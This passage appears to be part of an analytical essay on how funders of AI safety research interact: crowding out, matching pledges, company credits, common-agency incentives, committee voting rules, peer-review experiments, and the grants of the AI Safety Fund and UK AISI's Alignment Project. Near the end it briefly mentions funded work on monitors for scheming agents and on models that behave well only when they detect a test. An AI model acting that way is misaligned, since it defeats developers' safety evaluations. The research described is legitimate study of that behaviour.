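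With warm glow, it is also no longer true that moving wealth between funders leaves total funding unchanged. If wealth passes from a sponsor that gives mainly for the credit to a donor that cares mainly about the total, research funding rises. The sponsor hardly reduces its gift, while the donor raises its own by almost the whole amount transferred.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested the theory by pairing each participant with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. Participants could give money to buy the child books, and only the experimenters also contributed. Participants offset 97% of a further contribution taken from their own budgets when the experimenters gave little, and 82% when they gave a lot. This fits the theory, in which the pleasure of giving, or warm glow, becomes a larger part of the reason to give once the child has plenty of books. But warm glow had less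 than a twentieth of the weight that participants put on the total the child received.

It's unclear how well this applies to institutions. A grantmaker whose staff are paid to compare whole fields probably behaves more like the donor in the original model than a member of the public does. But a company that has publicly promised to support outside research gets something from its own gift that it wouldn't get from another funder's.

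The model also gets more complicated when the philanthropy can't find enough good projects to fund. If its staff can't review proposals quickly enough, a pool with its own reviewers can find projects that would have gone unfunded, and the philanthropy has no reason to cut its own grants. If good projects are scarce, the pool funds some that the philanthropy would have chosen, and the philanthropy's money goes unspent until the next year. The Alignment Project seemed to be limited more by money than by a lack of good projects, since AISI had promising applications that it couldn't fund. Even then, some of the extra spending can go to higher salaries for the same few researchers.

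Funders also want different things. Tallinn's priorities, as Manifund lists them, include speed limits on AI development and off-switches, which a developer is unlikely to pay for. A developer's gift for technical testing gives Tallinn no direct reason to stop funding work on off-switches. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) shows that when a model allows for such differences, government money can even increase private giving. In Chung's model, a diverse society gives more than a uniform one, but a polarised society gives less.

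Different aims offer less protection when one funder supports both causes. Suppose Tallinn paid only for off-switches, a company paid only for testing, and Coefficient paid for both. If £5 million of Tallinn's wealth moved to the company, Tallinn would cut his off-switch grants and the company would spend more on testing. Coefficient could then move £5 million from testing to off-switches and restore both totals. Faias and colleagues describe a general version of this that economists have proved. The original result holds for any group of donors linked by shared interests, as long as the links survive. Coefficient is an obvious candidate for the link in AI safety, because it supplies more than half of the money in Manifund's table and funds most parts of the field.

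### Waiting, splitting and committing first

Donors who know that someone else may fill a charity's funding gap have a reason to wait. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, met this problem because it advised both Good Ventures and many individuals. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she can spend her money elsewhere, and vice versa, so each has an incentive to keep quiet. GiveWell thought they should be honest with each other and pay half each.

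GiveWell faced a real version of this problem that year. A donor planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections, and wanted SCI to raise more than GiveWell's target of $6.3 million. SCI would still end up with $6.3 million if GiveWell counted the gift towards the target, but would have had $7.3 million if the donor had kept the plan secret until the end of the season. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, so that donors wouldn't be punished for sharing their plans.

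Good Ventures could have waited until individuals had given and then topped every charity up to its target. GiveWell calls this "funging", after fungibility. Someone who gave $100 to one charity would then only have moved $100 of Good Ventures' money to another. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared this with matching other donors' gifts and with "splitting", in which Good Ventures commits to a fair share of the gap. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*, the economist Nageeb Ali suggested mixing splitting and funging. In one version, Good Ventures would fill half of the gap, wait, and then fill half of whatever remained.

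The policies differ in what happens when other donors give another £10 million towards a large gap.

| Large funder's policy | Its response to another £10 million | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Top up to a target at the end | Cuts £10 million | None |
| Pay half, then half of what remains | Cuts £5 million | £5 million |
| Commit to a fixed share of the gap in advance | No change | £10 million |
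| Match gifts one to one | Adds £10 million | £20 million |

GiveWell chose splitting for 2015. It recommended that Good Ventures give the larger of two amounts, the $24.9 million needed to fill all of the most valuable gaps or the roughly $44.4 million needed to fill half of a wider set of good opportunities. The policy lasted one year. Since 2016, Good Ventures has given to these charities from a budget that doesn't depend on the size of their gaps.

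Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected to the 50% split. He argued that splitting treated other donors as opponents when they had done nothing to deserve it, and that Good Ventures was so much larger that its fair share was probably over 80%. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that individual giving could grow and that a share based on current giving would discourage it. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors?*, a forum post that quotes the exchange, points out a drawback of Karnofsky's policy. If large donors filled the obvious gaps, small donors might look for new projects instead of funding ones that everybody already knows about.

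Much of this disagreement depends on what the smaller donors would otherwise do with their money. Karnofsky guessed that they would spend it less well, which made it worth leaving some funding gaps for them to fill. That argument is stronger when a philanthropy is deciding how to treat a developer's contribution, because a developer that sees no need for its money may spend it on building more capable models, while a small donor whom Good Ventures displaces may still find a good charity.

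A pool can help because the partners can agree on their shares before any of them pays, as Alice and Bob were supposed to do. But it doesn't stop a partner from cutting its giving outside the pool, and it doesn't bind a philanthropy that stayed out and tops up the field afterwards.

Coefficient implicitly matches outside donations to grantees that limit any one funder's share of their income, so those donations don't displace other funding and may attract more.

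### When a match adds money

If a funder adds m pounds for every pound a partner gives, the partner pays 1/(1 + m) pounds for each pound of research, so a one-to-one match halves the price. A lump sum from outside doesn't change that price, which is why donors can offset so much of it by giving less. Bergstrom and Andreoni (1996), in *Do Government Subsidies Increase the Private Supply of Public Goods?*, found that a higher rate of government subsidy always increases the total supply of a shared good, provided that people want more of both that good and private goods as they get richer.

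That covers subsidies that depend on what donors give, but many matches are less conditional than they look. Suppose a philanthropy plans to give £10 million and a company offers to match it one to one. The lower price might lead the philanthropy to give only £7 million, since the research would still get £14 million. If the company would otherwise have given nothing, the match has added £4 million. If the company would have given £10 million anyway, the research would have had £20 million without the match, so it gets £6 million less. Ali told GiveWell that economists hadn't settled whether matching leads people to give half of what they otherwise would.

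Whether a match adds money depends on whether the matching funder would withhold its money if the partner did not contribute, and whether the partner gives more because of the offer. If the company would have paid anyway and the philanthropy had already promised its £10 million, the match adds nothing to the £20 million that was already coming.

Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges, a grantee that raises no outside money gets no matching money. But under the rules in the fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a gift can count even if the donor promised it before the pledge or had never heard of the pledge, as long as the money arrives after the pledge is made. The S-process algorithm still credits the pledge with the outside dollars the grantee needs to claim it. If a donor had already promised $100,000, the algorithm would credit a one-to-one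 pledge of $100,000 with attracting a gift that was already coming.

Loose rules make some sense, because donors can easily claim that a gift was unplanned and a grantee can't prove otherwise. The fund lets applicants exclude regular donors from the match, which would make the claimed leverage more believable, but doesn't require it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set a stricter rule in *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024), matching only new or increased donations. That rules out routine renewals, but not an increase that a donor had already decided on.

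In 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced a fixed grant with a match of $2 for every $1 that others gave to either of two funds, up to $3.5 million each, according to *EA Funds organisational update*. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, supported AI safety projects and is now closing, as its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF*. How much good a donation to that fund did depended on what Open Philanthropy would have done with unclaimed matching money. If it would have spent that money on projects 80% as good, each dollar given to the fund achieved about $1.40 worth of good rather than $3, because only a fifth of the $2 match counted as a gain.

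A challenge grant pays only if others reach a threshold. Tallinn, for example, offered Lightcone Commons $10 million if other funders contributed $10 million. If they have already promised $9 million, the next $1 million releases his full $10 million. If they had the full $10 million ready before he made the offer, the offer does not change how much they contribute, except perhaps by giving them the confidence to pay.

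### Company budgets and credits

A company's gift can also displace safety research that the company runs itself. In the worked example, the philanthropy cut £6 million after the company gave £10 million. If the company also funds £3 million of its gift by cutting its own safety team's budget, total safety spending rises by only £1 million. The outside research might still be worth more than the research it replaced, since an independent team can publish results that the company would prefer to keep quiet. But that benefit comes from independence, not additional funding, and the company shouldn't count the whole £10 million as new money.

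Whether a contribution adds money depends partly on which budget it came from. If a company sets aside a fixed amount for safety and pays the pool from it, every pound comes out of other safety work. A gift from its public affairs budget may displace only advertising. Comparing this year's safety spending with last year's isn't enough, because these companies are growing. If a developer had planned to double its outside grants from £10 million to £20 million, but kept them at £10 million and paid the other £10 million into a pool, it could truthfully report that it hadn't cut anything, even though its contribution added no money.

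OpenAI says it invests heavily in its own alignment research, which can be true even if its grant to the Alignment Project replaced other spending. It would be more useful for OpenAI to publish what it had planned to spend on internal and outside safety research before it agreed to the grant, and the actual figures a year later.

Credits, such as those promised to the AI Biosecurity Lab, are harder to value because their list price can exceed both what they cost the company and what they are worth to researchers. Suppose a company gives a pool credits listed at £10 million. If it has to turn paying customers away to provide the service, it gives up about £7 million, the price a large customer might have negotiated. If the grantees would have spent £2 million in cash on the service anyway and would have paid at most another £2 million for the rest of the credits, the gift is worth £4 million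 to them.

This matters for displacement because other funders may react to the announced figure. If a philanthropy tops the field up to a target and counts the credits at list price, it withdraws £10 million in cash. The researchers gain £4 million in useful services but lose £10 million they could have spent on anything, so they are £6 million worse off than if the company had given nothing. Even if the philanthropy cut only £6 million, they would be £2 million worse off.

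List prices can also understate what a contribution is worth to researchers. Early access to an unreleased model may not be for sale, and when computing is scarce, a guaranteed place in the queue can be worth more than the discount. Recipients can judge this better than the donor can. A fund could report cash and credits separately, count credits when researchers use them rather than when the company pledges them, and ask grantees what they would have paid. AISI has published none of this for Amazon's £5 million in credits, so other funders deciding how much to give can't tell how much of the need those credits have met.

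## Economic models of many funders steering one programme

Even when all the money in a pool is new, the funders have to agree on what it should buy and get someone to spend it that way. Economists study this as common agency, in which several principals (here, the funders) try to influence one agent (the programme manager). *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models principals who can observe the agent's results but not its actions. Each principal separately announces how it will reward those results.

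Research managers seldom get bonuses, but funders can still reward them by giving more the next year, or punish them by giving less or complaining to their employer.

### How separate incentives cancel out

*Incentives for Effort*, lecture notes from Avinash Dixit's 2009 Princeton course *Economics of Uncertainty*, works through a simple case. Suppose a developer wants better tools for monitoring AI agents, a foundation wants a mathematical theory of when models deceive people, and one manager works on both. Each extra unit of progress on monitoring is worth p to the developer and nothing to the foundation.

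Results depend partly on luck, so a manager whose rewards depend on results takes a risk and wants higher fixed pay in return. Call the cost of this c. It is higher when the manager dislikes risk more, when luck matters more and when extra effort becomes a burden sooner. S is the total reward the manager gets for each unit of progress on monitoring. A joint board would set S below p to limit the risk it has to pay for:

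S = p − cS, so S = p/(1 + c)

When the funders act separately, each of them makes that reduction. The developer offers p − cS. The foundation gains nothing from monitoring, so it offers −cS, which is a penalty. The penalty works like insurance: it takes away part of what the manager gains when monitoring goes well, so the manager accepts lower fixed pay and the foundation keeps the saving. Adding the two offers gives:

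S = p − 2cS, so S = p/(1 + 2c)

With n funders, the 2 becomes n. The table uses p = 10 and c = 1.

| Arrangement | Developer's reward for monitoring | Other funders' rewards, combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint contract | Shared | Shared | 5 |
| Two funders acting separately | 6.7 | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Five funders acting separately | 8.3 | −6.7 | 1.7 |
| Two funders, each allowed to reward only its own topic | 5 | 0 | 5 |

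The same thing happens to the foundation's theory work, so the manager ends up with weak reasons to do either. The foundation's penalty might be a warning that it will give less if monitoring takes up so much of the programme. But it is useful for the foundation to cancel the developer's influence if the developer is pushing the manager away from studies that might embarrass it.

Bernheim and Whinston describe the problem as free-riding, because each of J principals weighs only 1/J of the gain from more effort against the full extra cost of encouraging it. Separate incentives work as well as a joint contract if the agent already prefers what the principals jointly want, doesn't care which work to do, or is indifferent to financial risk. Otherwise they generally lead to a worse choice. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman show in *Common Agency and Coordination* that separate principals can still reach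 an efficient outcome if everyone has complete information. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a monitoring scheme that could lead principals to coordinate their incentives even when they can't see the agent's effort, but only for agents whose dislike of risk falls quickly as they get richer.

However, someone has to monitor the programme. Suppose an audit costs £30,000 and is worth £20,000 to each of three funders. They would be willing to split the cost, but none would order the audit alone, even if they agreed completely about what the manager should do.

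A single contract stops the funders' offers from cancelling out only if the funders also stop dealing with the manager separately. In one of Bernheim and Whinston's remedies, the principals (here, the funders) make their offers to an intermediary, who then makes one offer to the agent (the manager). The principals must have no direct dealings with the agent, and the intermediary must be indifferent to financial risk. Indifference to risk is a stronger condition than having no stake in the research, and a small charity would struggle to meet it. Side payments among the principals don't help if they can still approach the agent, because each can undo what the others have offered. Similarly, the foundation in NIH's alcohol trial failed as a barrier because the donors were already talking to NIH staff.

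Public bodies are a standard example of common agency because they answer to voters, courts and the media at the same time. *Incentives for Effort* acknowledges that in politics it is hard to stop principals from reacting to each other's results. Dixit's *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (2002) compares incentive theory with case studies of public organisations. AISI is in a similar position, since it answers to ministers, needs access to developers' models and has 15 partners in the Alignment Project.

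The formula also suggests that incentives can't do much in this field. Good safety research is hard to tell from lucky safety research, so c is probably large. If c is 9, even a united board offers a reward of 1 out of a possible 10, and two separate funders offer about 0.5. A coalition would probably gain more from choosing a manager who shares its aims than from refining how it rewards one who doesn't.

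### How a joint list drifts to the middle

Funders who agree on a manager still need a way to choose projects. Suppose three funders contribute equal amounts, enough for two projects in total, and each funder scores each of four proposals out of ten.

| Project | Developer | Agency | Foundation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: software to monitor AI agents | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4.7 |
| B: new benchmark | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
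| C: theory of deception | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4.7 |
| D: larger version of an existing test | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |

Averaging the scores selects projects B and D, as does a veto rule that rejects any project with a score below 4. If one enthusiastic funder is enough to get a project funded, A and C are selected instead. Lowest-common-denominator drift can therefore happen without any funder blocking a project, because averaging alone rejects both projects that received a 9.

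Whether that is a mistake depends on the reason for the nines. If the developer's engineers know that a missing tool is delaying the whole field, the highest score is the best guide to project A's value. If they have overrated the project, the average is a better guide. If the company wants the pool to pay for software it would otherwise have to buy, only the other two funders' scores are worth using. The next table applies each reading to all four projects.

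| What the highest score reflects | Value of B and D | Value of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Insight (count the highest score) | 12 | 18 |
| Error (count the average) | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Self-interest (ignore the highest score) | 11 | 5 |

If the nines reflect either insight or error, backing the enthusiasts is worthwhile when the chance of insight is above one in four. That threshold rises to one in two if the alternative to insight is self-interest. A coalition should therefore be more willing to trust a lone enthusiast who has nothing to gain from the grant.

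Scores out of ten may also understate the value lost under the consensus rules, because a funder who thinks the theory of deception could be worth fifty ordinary benchmarks can give it no more than a 10.

### Why investors let one partner decide

Venture capitalists face much the same choice, and many of them change their rule as companies mature. For *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American venture capital firms and got answers from 35. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% of the firms let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless somebody used a veto. The share that let one partner decide fell to 20% at the next stage and was lower still for mature companies, where firms wanted a majority or unanimity. Because most of these firms invest at every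 stage, bolder firms backing younger companies can't fully explain the difference.

Early investments have extremely uneven returns. In the data that Malenko and colleagues used, at least three-quarters of seed rounds returned nothing, while the best 1% returned about 125 times the money or more, compared with 20 times for later rounds. A firm can afford to back many failed seed investments because most of the profit comes from the best one. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues' *Catching outliers*, the later version of the paper, reports that investors say they use the champion rule to catch outliers.

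In the model, a project's value is the sum of many separate characteristics, such as its technology, its team and the demand for its product. Each partner has accurate information about one of them and none about the rest. If extreme values are common enough, a project with an enormous total value usually gets most of it from one exceptional characteristic and is mediocre in other ways. Most partners will therefore see a mediocre project, and only the one who sees the exceptional characteristic has a reason to vote for it. If extreme values are rare, the best projects are good in most respects and a majority will recognise them.

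In a numerical example in the paper, a fund with five partners makes 25 investments. Between them, the partners can see five of each project's 20 characteristics. The chance that at least one investment returns ten times the money or more is 55.7% if one vote is enough to invest, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity. Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that these figures exaggerate the differences, because in the example what one partner sees is unrelated to what the others see.

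Partners also vote differently under different rules. Suppose three partners are considering a project that costs 10. If one yes vote is enough, a partner's vote matters only when the other two have seen nothing exciting. If what they saw is worth −1 each on average, the partner needs to see a value of at least 12 to vote yes. Under unanimity, a partner's vote matters only when the other two have both seen something good, worth perhaps 4 each, so a value of 2 is enough. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) describes the same trade-off. It opens with the firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, which let a single vote approve an investment because it wanted to invest in more companies. A lower threshold makes approval easier but also makes each member less willing to vote yes, so a funder that adopts a champion rule may get fewer bold grants than it hoped for.

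The argument for champions also depends on partners wanting roughly the same thing. When each partner cares mostly about their own part of the project, they push pet projects too hard, and Malenko and colleagues find that requiring more votes works better. A government, a foundation and a developer have much less in common than partners in one investment firm. The model therefore supports using champions among philanthropies with similar aims more than it supports letting a developer champion grants in a mixed pool.

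It is also unclear how closely safety research resembles seed investing. A new theory of deception could prove worthless or transform the field, whereas a larger version of an existing test is likely to be moderately useful. That would justify letting a single champion approve exploratory work while requiring a majority for routine work. But nobody can calculate a return multiple for an alignment paper, and years later the coalition might still not agree on which grant was the outlier.

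### When a joint decision is better

The theory behind consensus dates back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It shows that a majority of independent judges is more reliable than any one of them, provided that each is right more often than not. If each funder correctly judges whether a project is worth its cost 70% of the time, a majority vote among three funders is right 78% of the time, and one among five is right 84% of the time.

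Averaging scores helps in the same way. If a typical funder's score is off by 3 points, the average of three independent scores is off by about 1.7. But if the funders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all consult the same few experts, the average is still off by about 2.4. AI safety is a small field, so a coalition of 16 members may have far fewer than 16 independent opinions.

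Scale also matters in the scoring example, because each funder has put in two-thirds of the cost of a project and could not pay for even its favourite alone. The champion rule depends on the shared pot, since the agency and the foundation cover two-thirds of project A.

A joint programme can also avoid duplication. If the agency and the foundation would otherwise each spend £400,000 on nearly identical benchmarks, one shared list frees £400,000 for something else. The saving is smaller for tests of a developer's model, because a second team that independently gets the same result makes it more believable.

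Pooling is therefore most likely to improve a programme's direction when funders have similar aims and different information, when their main problem is honest error, or when the work is too expensive for any of them alone. It is most likely to weaken it when the best projects look good to only one informed funder. A coalition can be in both situations at once, which is a reason not to use a single rule for all of its money.

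### Rules that follow from the models

A coalition that wants clear direction can delegate the programme to one manager, with one written set of goals and no private instructions from individual funders. This prevents the funders' incentives from cancelling each other out, but it loses their separate judgements. The manager can recover some of those judgements by collecting the funders' scores before deciding. A rule that funders contact the manager only through the board, or copy each other in on every message, would be a practical substitute for the ban on direct dealing in Bernheim and Whinston's model.

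Reserved shares let each funder choose some projects that the others can't block. Both kinds of model support them, because a funder that controls its own share has less reason to penalise the manager for another funder's topic, and an informed enthusiast can act without persuading the rest. In the scoring example, the funders could use the average to choose B and then let the developer choose A. That pair is worth 15 if the high scores reflect insight, 10.7 if they reflect error and 8.5 if they reflect self-interest, so it is never the best choice or the worst. The S-process algorithm gives recommenders something similar by letting them take turns.

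Taking turns also gives funders less reason to exaggerate their scores. If the highest score always wins, the foundation can secure the benchmark by scoring it 10. But reserved shares make it easier for funders to act in their own interest, so a funder shouldn't be able to spend its share on work that saves it money or promotes its products.

Vetoes are most useful for preventing disasters. Malenko and colleagues show that their argument reverses when the danger is an extremely bad outcome, because only one partner may see the fatal flaw, and a unanimity rule lets that partner stop the project. A failed research grant usually loses only the money spent on it, but a study that might publish instructions for a biological weapon could do far more harm, so one well-informed objection should be enough to stop it until somebody has checked.

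For ordinary disagreements, a coalition could limit each funder to one veto per round. In a round of four proposals, this would not protect A and C, because the agency could veto A and the developer could veto C. In a round of 60 grants, however, the three funders could block at most three. The coalition would also need to bar funders from vetoing proposals in which they have a conflict of interest, since a developer with only one veto would probably use it on the study of its own model.

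The coalition also needs exit rules, because a funder that can leave at any time effectively has a veto. Under the champion rule, the foundation gives the two winning projects a total of 5 points, compared with 11 for B and D, so it has a strong reason to threaten to leave. If it left with its third of the money, the others could afford only one project. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, too, any principal can stop the agent from taking part, so an arrangement lasts only if each principal gets at least what it would have had without the arrangement.

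Banning funders from leaving a pooled fund would remove their last defence against a bad manager. A better rule would require them to pay for a whole round before seeing the shortlist, and let them leave only between rounds, after covering their share of any grants still running. A funder could then refuse to join the next round, but it couldn't threaten to withdraw from the current one to get a project off the shortlist.

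## Experiments on review panels and the AI funds' own grant lists

The models of joint choice assume that each funder has a settled opinion of a project and keeps it when others disagree. Experiments with scientific reviewers, mostly in medicine, suggest that opinions are less stable. None of the experiments involved several funders with different aims, so they are only indirect evidence about lowest-common-denominator drift. The AI funds' own grants are more direct evidence, but they are few and could be explained in several ways.

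### How reviewers treat unusual ideas

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly gave each 15 of the 150 short proposals to score from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

The team measured a proposal's novelty by checking whether each pair of its subject keywords had ever appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical articles. Other things being equal, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, but a little novelty raised scores.

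This effect is large, but it is less certain than the random assignment makes it look, because the team could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel the proposal was. The estimate uses 689 of the 2,130 scores and adjusts for each proposal's topic and format and its author's record. Without adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average.

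*Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* (Krieger and Nanda, 2021) studied a drug company's internal competition for "transformative" projects. Employees watched 12 teams present, in three sessions of four, and rated each project on five qualities. The organisers told them to give transformational potential triple weight. In 61 cases, an employee then divided a hypothetical $100 among the four projects in a session, with their own overall ratings on the screen.

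The average project got $25. The employees gave the projects they had rated highest for impact $5.89 to $9.24 less than their own ratings implied. A project with top marks for transformational potential and the lowest mark for speed lost about $9.50.

The company's real selection panel seemed more willing to take risks. One of the four projects it funded came ninth in the employees' overall ratings but third for transformational potential. One project is weak evidence, but people who are accountable for the results may choose differently from people allocating pretend money.

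In both studies, each person judged the proposals alone. A preference for safe projects can therefore exist before any funders meet, and a foundation that relies on outside reviewers may have it too. Blaming pooling would require evidence that joint decisions make the preference stronger. The drug company study is closer to a funder's situation because the employees had to divide a fixed budget, but they all worked for one company and didn't have to bargain.

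### Seeing other people's scores

Joint decisions could strengthen the preference if critics persuade enthusiasts more easily than the reverse. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two medical research competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a made-up range of scores, presented as other experts', and could then change their own score.

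Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by an average of 0.76 points, on scales of eight or nine points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Some of this gap may come from comparing reviewers who started at different points, since very high scorers mostly saw lower scores and very low scorers mostly saw higher ones. Among reviewers with middling scores, who could have seen either, the simplest comparison gives a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56. When Lane and colleagues compare the same person's reviews of different proposals, the cut is 0.91 and the rise is 0.51. The cut is larger than the rise in all three comparisons, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

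Suppose one funder gives a project 8 and two others give it 4. The enthusiast sees two lower scores, while each sceptic sees one matching score and one higher score. In the experiment, reviewers whose own score fell inside the range they saw hardly changed it. The enthusiast would therefore probably lower their score, while the sceptics would keep theirs. A lone critic would face similar pressure to raise their score but, based on these figures, would change it less.

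Funders may react differently from anonymous scientists. A reviewer can reasonably take a stranger's low score as a sign of a flaw they missed, but a foundation has less reason to do so when a developer gives a low score to a proposal to test its own model. But funders know who disagreed with them and may need that partner's money next year. A coalition could limit both effects by collecting all scores before sharing any and using those original scores in the decision.

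### Agreement within and between panels

Discussion can make panel members agree more without making their choices more reliable. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

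Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported related results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so each panel had reached a consensus that other panels did not share. A coalition whose members agree after a meeting may likewise have found only one of several possible grant lists.

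The applications in the NIH experiment were all good enough to win funding eventually, which makes agreement harder to reach. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, avoided this problem by using the full range of applications to four Norwegian funders. They analysed 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews in their data set. Differences between applications accounted for only 18% to 29% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores, depending on the funder.

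Averaging more reviews makes scores more reliable, but only gradually. By the standard formula, the average score from three funders with one reviewer each would have a reliability of about 0.40 to 0.55. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take eight to 14 reviewers. Replacing unusual reviewers wouldn't help much, because stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expect small improvements from clearer criteria and more structured reviews.

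This is the only one of these studies with data from several funders, but each funder scored its own applications, so it doesn't show whether a cancer charity and a public research council would disagree about the same proposal.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research grants, found very high agreement among the usually three experts who reviewed each proposal, both before and after they met. The statistical methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the NIH results, but the study suggests that some review systems work much better than others.

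Disagreement may matter most among the strongest applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the best. Some of this gap is due to chance, since two reviewers who each reject most proposals will often reject the same one. But a fund that can afford only one proposal in ten still has to choose among the applications that divide reviewers.

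This gives joint calls an advantage unrelated to funders' aims. A divisive proposal with a 20% chance of winning over any one panel has a 49% chance of winning over at least one of three independent panels. Weak proposals also get three chances. The advantage shrinks if a single team draws up the shortlist, as AISI did for the Alignment Project.

### What the AI Safety Fund bought

The Frontier Model Forum lists the recipients and titles of the 11 grants in the AI Safety Fund's 2025 round, which is enough to classify them roughly.

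| Subject | Grants | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 4 | California Institute of Technology, Faculty, FutureHouse, SecureBio |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois |
| Groups of AI agents | 2 | Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto |
| Monitoring models and resisting attacks | 2 | Apollo Research, FAR.AI |

FutureHouse's project title mentions only benchmarks for experimental design, but the organisation builds AI for biology. FAR.AI's project, which measures a gap between models' safeguards and attackers, could also count as cybersecurity. Five of the recipients are independent research organisations, four are universities and two are companies.

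Seven of the projects mainly measure what models can do, how much they help people or how well their safeguards work. Three others build tools: Apollo's monitors for scheming agents, the California institute's detector for disguised biological threats, and a system for overseeing networks of agents. The Toronto project studies how sanctions regulate the behaviour of groups of AI agents.

The list resembles what funders might choose by averaging their scores. A biosecurity benchmark is useful both to a developer's safety team and to a foundation that wants public evidence, so neither has much reason to object. Judging by the titles, none of the projects studies how a developer itself behaves. But the two projects on groups of agents are less obvious choices, and a project's method may be more ambitious than its short title suggests.

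### What the Alignment Project bought

UK AISI says its 60 grants span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but its announcement doesn't give totals for each field. The announcement features three projects, and some other grantees have described theirs.

| Project | Approach | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Building a safer kind of AI system | LawZero, a nonprofit |
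| Incentives and information for AI systems | Economics | Academics at Yale, MIT and elsewhere |
| More predictable training | Mathematics of optimisation | Stanford University |
| Models that recognise tests | Experiments on AI models | ELLIS Institute, a research institute |
| Two projects on trustworthy and secure AI | AI research | Fellows of Amii, a Canadian AI institute |

The economists, led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, will study "memory design", which relies on developers' ability to make an AI system forget. This may let developers shape its behaviour in ways that wouldn't work on people. The Stanford team is working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Existing optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The team's method should follow a known probability distribution, and the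 grant will pay to test it at a meaningful scale. Either project could fail completely, a risk that distinguishes them from a larger version of an existing test.

The ELLIS Institute project is closer to developers' current concerns and could embarrass them. It studies whether models can detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its developer's own safety results become less reassuring. The institute's grant comes from DSIT, not a developer, and supports five researchers for two years.

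Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang lead the two Canadian projects (Amii, 2026). CIFAR paid for both with earmarked money, so the list may reflect the earmark as well as AISI's preferences.

These six projects show that the coalition funded some work that was neither routine nor obviously useful to every partner. They aren't a representative sample, since AISI picked three to show the range of its grants and the other grantees publicised their own, so we can't tell from them what share went to theory or to universities.

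### A single funder's call

Breadth alone isn't a sign of compromise. For its 2025 call for technical safety research, Coefficient Giving drew up a list of research areas with its technical advisers and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The list covers 21 areas, according to the funding-listings site Granted AI, including attacks on models, model transparency and the "psychology" of language models. Coefficient was open to funding anything from credits for running models to the launch of a new organisation, and it encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics to apply.

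AISI's agenda went further outside AI research. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a forum post from the launch, called it "surprisingly theoretical / broad" and pointed to information theory, game theory and cognitive science. But a call shows only what a funder invited, so this comparison can't establish that AISI's grants were bolder than Coefficient's.

AISI had some room to fund work that Coefficient, the largest donor, wasn't funding. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counts about $12 million in Coefficient grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is roughly three times that. Transformer used its own classification and gets most of its funding from Coefficient. Coefficient's 2025 call would have narrowed the gap.

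A grant list can also differ from a funder's priorities even when partners don't vote on it. NSF chose its AI safety projects alone, but they probably matched Coefficient's priorities less closely than the Alignment Project's grants matched AISI's.

### Why the lists differ

The wording of the calls explains most of the AI Safety Fund's list. Every grant fits one of the subjects named in Meridian's calls, and the one-year limit and preference for practical results favoured a benchmark over a theory of deception. A single funder using the same text would probably have made similar grants. If the funders settled for a lowest common denominator, they most likely did so when they agreed on the topics, before any reviewer saw a proposal.

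The Alignment Project's grant list is better explained by its staff. AISI's alignment team wrote the agenda and made most of the rejections. Some of the project's advisers also clearly preferred theory. On the UK AISI site, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln both praise the project's search for "provable guarantees". The list therefore shows that a coalition can fund unusual work when it delegates most of the choice to a team with strong opinions. It is much weaker evidence about what 16 partners would choose by voting.

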